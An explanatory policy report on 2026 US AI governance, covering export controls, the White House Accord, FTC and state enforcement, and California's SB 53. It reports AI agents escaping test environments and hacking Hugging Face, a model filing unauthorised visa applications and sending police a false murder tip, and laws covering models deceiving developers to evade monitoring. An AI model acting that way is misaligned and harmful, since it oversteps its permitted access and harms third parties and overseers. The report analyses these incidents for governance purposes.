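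That last condition could fill a gap, because most schemes barely address how companies use unreleased models internally. But a review just before launch is a late check on internal use, since staff may already have been using the model for months.

Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The omission is hard to defend on security grounds, because a check before release matters more for these models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

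One practical explanation is that the leading downloadable models come from China, whose developers are unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. Testers can still examine these models after release, as they did with Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a 30-day review gives defenders some time to prepare, but models with similar abilities could be free to download within about half a year.

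### The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits

In early 2026 the government had instead pressed Anthropic to relax its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reported, and two lawsuits were unresolved in May.

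A defender of the Pentagon could argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, which can damage its business well beyond the lost contract.

The case also shows that a government can penalise a company for keeping a promise as well as for breaking one. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

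The dispute made the June controls look less neutral. Letters like the Commerce Department's had gone out before, mostly about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this one unprecedented. It noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon designation. No public evidence establishes whether that is true. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

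### Was it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the new system is voluntary in name only. It says the government now decides what standard the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, without clear authority from Congress. It warns that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested.

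Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach, which Trump had promised to undo.

The order formally disclaims any licensing power, but administration officials have sometimes described the system differently. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald.

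OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence for the critics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited it at the government's request, which he called "bad news". The request clearly changed what OpenAI did, but why the company agreed is less certain. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process, and companies have also held back dangerous models by choice.

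Fear of the Commerce Department would be enough to explain it, though. In an invented example, waiting 12 days costs a developer $60 million, and the developer believes that refusing would carry a 20 per cent chance of an 18-day shutdown costing $500 million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.20 × $500 million, or $100 million, so the developer waits even though no rule requires it to. After 12 June, no company could assume that the chance of a shutdown was zero.

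For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its models. For other companies and later releases, the term "licensing" overstates the government's legal power and makes the system sound more predictable than it is. A normal licensing system has published criteria and usually lets a company appeal a refusal, whereas developers facing an unpublished framework can neither see the criteria nor appeal.

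The critics disagree more about the solution than about the problem. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic's June statement also supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Thierer's complaint about burdens would also apply to a public licensing law.

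If a developer released a covered model without offering it for review and the Commerce Department took no action, that would be a clear test. But outsiders might not be able to tell that the model was covered, because a classified process sets the threshold.

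## The September 2026 White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted the text online, but the testing framework that officials had finished in August is not public. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

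The accord is a government-brokered pledge, like the 2023 one. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The one-page text covers how a company supervises its own work. It omits the 2023 promises on watermarks, rewards for finding flaws and research on social problems.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments. No Chinese or European developer signed either. xAI, which had not joined the 2023 pledge, did sign. The accord says that every company training and deploying frontier models should have such controls, but only six have promised to have them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that far more companies deploy these models than train them, and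 that it is unclear whether the deployers will follow the accord.

### Four layers of control

Each signatory agreed to set up the following:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
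2. An internal team. It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent body assesses whether the same controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it makes sure the company fixes what they find.

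If an AI agent in a training run finds a way onto the internet, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should work out why the restriction failed and whether other runs have the same weakness. The auditor should test the repair independently, and if the repair is late, the board committee should ask executives why.

The extra layers are useful because the people who run a control may not notice what it misses. For example, OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every run where models used tools, and a separate team or an outsider might have found that gap sooner. The accord also addresses a known weakness, since most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received a zero for internal audit.

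### What the text leaves to the companies

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. For example, one company might require staff to respond to a serious alert within 30 minutes and meet that target nine times out of ten, while another allows 24 hours and always meets its target. The second company would get the better audit result, even though its models could do far more damage before anyone responded.

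The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two auditors could examine the same controls in different ways and both claim to have followed the accord.

| Question | The accord, 29 September | Added on 3 December |
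|---|---|---|
| How strong must the controls be? | "Robust" | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | A deadline for hiring one |
| What method must the auditor use? | None specified | Nothing |
| When must the first audit finish? | No date | No date |
| Must the company publish the findings? | No, they go to a board committee | No |
| What finding would stop a training run or a release? | None specified | Nothing |

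The biggest difference from the Seoul commitments is that the accord sets no condition for stopping. A company must fix problems but may keep training the model while it does so.

In July, a bipartisan group of six House members had already proposed a stricter version of the audit. Developers of the most powerful models would have to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A company could still choose a lenient auditor, but accreditation would set a minimum level of competence.

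### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, set out from a White House statement. (The statement listed Elon Musk's company as SpaceX, which now contains his AI business.)

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
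| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for putting technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the board committee meet and check progress |

The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

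The order of the dates also limits what directors can learn from the first review. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and adopt its minimum standards on 31 January, the same day its board committee meets. The auditor would have had a month to examine the controls, but no standards to measure them against. Directors could confirm that the company had a team, an auditor and a document, but they would know little about whether the controls worked.

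By early December, OpenAI appeared to have made the most visible start, having named its four outside evaluators in November. METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but that work began before the accord, so it is poor evidence of the accord's effect.

xAI may be a better test, because it had earlier failed the AI Safety Index and weakened its promise of outside testing. If it hires a serious auditor by the end of the year, the accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

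### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

Most of the officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around 1 February, just after the companies' January deadline.

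Its first big test came within a week, when the task force said on 9 October that Anthropic had disclosed past incidents of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. An official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

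The task force responded that all AI companies, including those that had not signed the accord, "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". A month earlier, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration's testing framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models.

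The statement called reporting a "critical national security obligation" but cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not report. Eight days later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". For now, the government can ask companies questions, and they have reasons to answer after what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, but nobody has identified a fine for refusing.

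### Can anyone punish a broken promise?

A company may break the law by misleading people about what it does, though breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

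The FTC has used this law for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are also promises that companies largely write for themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore reasonably notes that publishing the AI commitments could let the FTC punish companies that fail to keep them.

The strength of a case would depend on exactly what the company said. For example, if a hypothetical signatory, Cedar, told customers in February that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a good case, because that is a false statement of fact and a bank choosing an AI supplier might well rely on it.

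The case would be weaker if Cedar signed the accord intending to hire an auditor but missed the deadline, because breaking a promise does not make it a lie. The FTC would have to show that Cedar never planned to hire an auditor, or that it let customers go on believing that an audit had taken place.

If Cedar hired an auditor but its controls were poor, the FTC would have to prove that they were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. A pledge with a December deadline, such as "hire an external auditor by 31 December", is much easier to prove false.

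Cedar might also argue that it made its promise to the president, and that no customer bought anything because of it. Some of the real signatories would find that defence difficult to make. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). By saying this, he encouraged the public to rely on the promise.

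### Why the FTC is a limited threat

Even a strong case would probably not produce a fine at first, because the FTC can usually only obtain an order telling a company to stop after a first deceptive claim. If the company then violates the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order.

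The maximum penalty was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose Cedar is already under an order and again falsely tells 1,000 business customers that it has had an audit. An honest audit would have cost $20 million. If each customer counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is about $53 million. Leaving reputation aside, Cedar would then save money by paying for the audit only if the chance of getting caught were above 38 per cent (20 ÷ 53). If the court counts one false statement, the maximum is $53,000, far less than the cost of the audit.

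The accord could do more to raise that chance. An auditor makes the board more likely to learn of a failure, but the board does not have to tell anyone else. The FTC can demand documents, but it needs a reason to start investigating. A company can also openly withdraw its promise, and then it is no longer misleading anyone about its current practice.

Politics may affect enforcement more than any of these factors. Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, so he should hear early if a company falls behind. But he also works for an administration that has presented the accord as a success, and private citizens cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act if he decides not to act.

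### Claims by investors and states

Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, shareholders can sue over a false statement that mattered to the price of their shares, but they must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a material error in its registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic filed such a statement this autumn. A company that falsely claimed in a registration statement that an auditor had confirmed its controls would take a much larger legal risk than it did by signing the accord.

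Companies protect themselves by warning investors of risks in advance, which makes it hard for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told. According to a lawsuit that quotes its filing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A warning gives less protection if it describes a problem as a possibility when the problem has already happened.

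States can also sue under their own consumer laws, and some already have, as in the Texas suit against OpenAI. Florida accused the company in June of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases mostly concern harm to users of a product, so a win for the states would not settle whether a company is liable for skipping a promised audit.

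### The November suit to stop frontier development

Four non-profits went further on 12 November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

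Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad Californian law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The main argument has four steps:

1. The companies' own leaders say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.
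2. The companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.
3. Models have already broken into outside systems, and the risk will grow as they become more capable.
4. A court should therefore order the companies to stop.

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

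The first and third steps rest largely on the companies' own admissions. The fourth is much harder, because halting the main work of several of the world's richest companies goes far beyond the orders judges are used to giving, such as to clean up a polluted site or withdraw a false advertisement. The companies can point out that no law forbids building a frontier model, that much of the alleged harm lies in the future, and that rivals abroad would carry on. As private parties suing under this California statute, the plaintiffs must also show that they themselves have lost money or property.

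The case is little more than three weeks old and does not depend on whether anyone has broken the accord, but it affects the accord in two ways. The companies could cite their new auditors and board committees as evidence that they are taking care. But much of the evidence against them comes from their own warnings and incident reports. If the suit succeeds, lawyers may advise companies to publish less, and most voluntary schemes depend on what companies choose to publish.

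### Arguments for and against the accord

The Cato Institute makes the fullest case for the accord. It argues that an audit can find a faulty procedure before it hurts anyone, and that companies can change their controls as models change without waiting for Congress. Because companies can choose their own auditors, the government does not need a licensing system, which can bring delays and political favours. If something did go wrong, a court could use the records to see whether the company had been reckless or had suffered a true accident. In time, judges might treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

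The argument about records is good, and it could matter in ordinary negligence cases long before the FTC acts. The argument about choosing auditors is less convincing. A specialist auditor gives the public confidence only if it can give a client bad news without losing the client's business, and a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict.

Cato also has serious doubts about the accord. A new developer could ignore it, and small companies had no say in rules that courts may later apply to them. The text also puts no limits on the government, which Cato thinks invites abuse. It does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or whether officials could respond to a bad audit with export controls, as they did with Anthropic's models in June.

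Critics who want stronger rules, including the plaintiffs in San Francisco, point to the danger of the technology. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to regulate itself when its products could kill everyone. Their complaint lists incidents over the summer at companies that already had safety teams and published frameworks, which gives them reason to doubt that another team and another document will be enough. Defenders of the accord can reply that it adds an outside check that most of these companies lacked. That argument will be stronger once the auditors have been named and have completed some work.

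Both groups of critics could get some of what they want from legislation. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many of the accord's principles. Democrats won control of Congress in November. California has already passed laws on AI auditors.

A law could also remove the antitrust risk that companies take when they cooperate. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that a public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Setting audit standards together is much easier to defend than slowing down together. But an agreement that all the companies would stop at a certain danger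 level, which is the most important thing missing from the accord, would invite the same complaint.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the companies agreed their deadlines in Washington, several of them were at Buckingham Palace for another voluntary text. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks that produced ten principles. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them on 4 December.

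Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. This group includes the two large American companies missing from the accord. Meta and xAI are not among the participants named in press reports.

The principles cover more subjects than the accord but require less. Under them, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026) and should support fulfilling work. Developers and the businesses that use AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). Few people would object to these principles, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken them. The text does not call for anyone to hire an auditor or meet a deadline, and it is not meant to prescribe a regulatory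 system (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

The principles go further than the accord by calling for absolute limits on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself, but they say that these limits will need an international agreement, as Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reported. No such agreement exists yet. The British government hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to bring together countries willing to regulate AI.

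## California's frontier AI law

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, legally requires large developers in California to follow their own published safety frameworks, but it does not set a safety standard of its own. The White House Accord, by contrast, is a promise that companies made to the president.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and called its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it into law on 29 September 2025.

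### Which developers have which duties

SB 53 has two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The table follows the statute's text in AGORA.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
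|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
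| Avoid misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's penalty clause (last row) would not apply to a start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold and concealed a critical safety incident, although other laws might. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, but it acknowledged in the law that it might need to pass further legislation if their models became dangerous.

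### What companies must disclose

The framework must cover ten topics. Several are familiar from the Seoul commitments, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights. A less familiar topic is the risk from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law thus requires something that the Seoul signatories had promised but did not always do.

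Companies must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. The law defines frontier models by the amount of training computation, so companies can no longer decide for themselves that a model is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition covers four kinds of event:

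- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

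If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and did $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, the incident would not meet any of the first three definitions. The agent's developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

The public will not see most of what the state receives, because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records law. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years so an investigator can check what they removed.

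The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

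### When a company skips its own safeguard

Suppose a large developer called Elm publishes a framework that promises outside tests for biological-weapons risks before each release. The tests cost $20 million. Elm skips them to meet a launch date and writes in its transparency report that it followed the framework.

1. Elm has violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.
2. It has probably violated the law again by misstating its compliance. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but Elm knew it had skipped the tests.
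3. An employee responsible for these risks tells the attorney general, the only person who can sue for the penalty.
4. If the attorney general wins, the penalty depends on how severe each violation was.

Elm would pay at most $2 million for two violations, a tenth of the $20 million it saved by skipping outside tests. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to pay for such tests, there was a 10 per cent chance of public discovery, which would cost the company $100 million in business. Adding the fine raises the expected loss from $10 million to 0.10 × ($2 million + $100 million), or $10.2 million, which is still less than the $20 million Elm saved.

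The disclosure rules could matter more than the fine. If whistleblower protections and mandatory reports raise the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, the expected loss becomes $30.6 million and the tests become the cheaper choice. A court could also count more than two violations, because the statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation.

Elm could also legally avoid the promise by deleting it from its framework before the launch, then publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, has said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it is honest and follows the current version.

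### What the law leaves to the companies

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or require an audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, and its transparency reports must summarise how far they were involved. A company that used outside assessors very little could apparently satisfy both requirements by disclosing this.

California does not approve models before release. Officials may not see a model's transparency report until the day the public gets the model. SB 53 does not let the attorney general order the model off the market, even if the report reveals a serious danger.

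### What companies published in the first year

The largest American developers already had safety frameworks when the law took effect, so there was no rush of new ones like the one before the Paris summit. The clearest change was that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents for regulators alongside their main policies. California's law was not the only reason for this change, because OpenAI's document also covers the European rules.

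SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company with two documents could therefore face a penalty for claiming to follow the more ambitious one while ignoring it, even if it argued that the law binds it only to the one written for California.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the company released it without the safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become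 the law's first test.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

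OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports both sides in part. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High as a precaution. It also had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. However, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could imply that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use. It also lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

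OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use did not protect against harm well enough to meet the standard for a report on internal safeguards. If The Midas Project has read the framework correctly, the company's own account is strong evidence of the violation.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He has an interest in the law's success, since the California Legislature's analysis lists Encode among SB 53's sponsors, but his objection is reasonable because a company that writes a binding rule and then explains what it meant has an advantage over anyone trying to enforce it. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but no court has decided whether to treat a safety framework the same way.

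Good faith would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable, good-faith statements but not for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI said it would make its meaning clearer in future versions of its framework, which would help with later models but would not change what the framework required in February.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, there is no public sign of a ruling or penalty. The statute made the dispute more serious, because The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise. But the dispute was over one unclear passage, which OpenAI could have fixed before the release.

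### Why the Hugging Face lawsuit relies on older laws

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. His office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian laws.

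California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, though the allegations seem to fit SB 53.

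SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. There is no sign that the attack injured anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage, so it would have to qualify as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. It is debatable whether escaping from a test environment counts as such deception.

The state is also using the older laws to seek an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance, neither of which SB 53 offers. These orders could change how OpenAI tests its models. The financial penalties are small by comparison. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The case names two OpenAI organisations, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum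 penalty for a single SB 53 violation.

An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the state may still be able to use SB 53 in this case. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

The investigation has already produced more information than OpenAI had volunteered. By the time of the lawsuit, the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, about a third of the more than 80 it told investigators about, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks, and outsiders cannot tell how serious the unpublished ones were.

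CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the company had not answered detailed questions about other attacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on these claims.

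The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is still unknown. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A low number could mean that little went wrong or that most failures fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

### Laws for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that could fill part of the gap on audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee these organisations, which must show that they have suitable expertise. The California State Senate announced that the law takes effect on 1 January.

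AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), banned conflicts of interest and made the state agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct.

These laws regulate auditors but do not add a requirement to SB 53 that frontier developers hire them. They could still help fill a gap in the White House Accord, which sets no qualifications for auditors. But SB 813 takes effect the day after the signatories' deadline for engaging an auditor, so companies will have to choose their first auditors before the state's verification system starts.

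### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the agreed terms, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

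Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The lawmakers behind these three states' laws do not think the laws are enough. On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who are among the country's most active AI legislators, asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but turned to a voluntary agreement because it could start sooner.

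### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. It asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, and warned that start-ups often could not afford to comply. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objected that what OpenAI called "harmonisation" was really substitution. Harmonised rules use the same definitions and reduce duplicate paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own. Under substitution, a company that satisfies one government no longer has to satisfy the other.

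SB 53 lets a company follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own, if the Office of Emergency Services accepts it as at least as strict. A company that then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. This reduces paperwork while keeping the state's power to enforce the rule, which seems a sensible compromise.

In August 2026 OpenAI changed its position and asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. These rules would address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack a month earlier.

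Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the extra staff, technology and committees could create a "moat" shielding established companies from new competitors, though he accepted that the law's protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. It had already started paying for better monitoring, so a legal duty would force its rivals to bear similar costs.

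The objection that regulation protects large AI companies from smaller competitors is weak against the present law, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework. The objection would be stronger if California extended expensive monitoring requirements to every frontier developer. Even then, a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations is not a typical start-up, and an escaped agent can do as much damage regardless of who trained it.

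### Could Congress override the states?

Federal law can override state law, which is known as pre-emption. SB 53 acknowledges this and gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. (California uses the same power over its own cities and counties, which may not make new rules of their own for frontier developers on catastrophic risk.)

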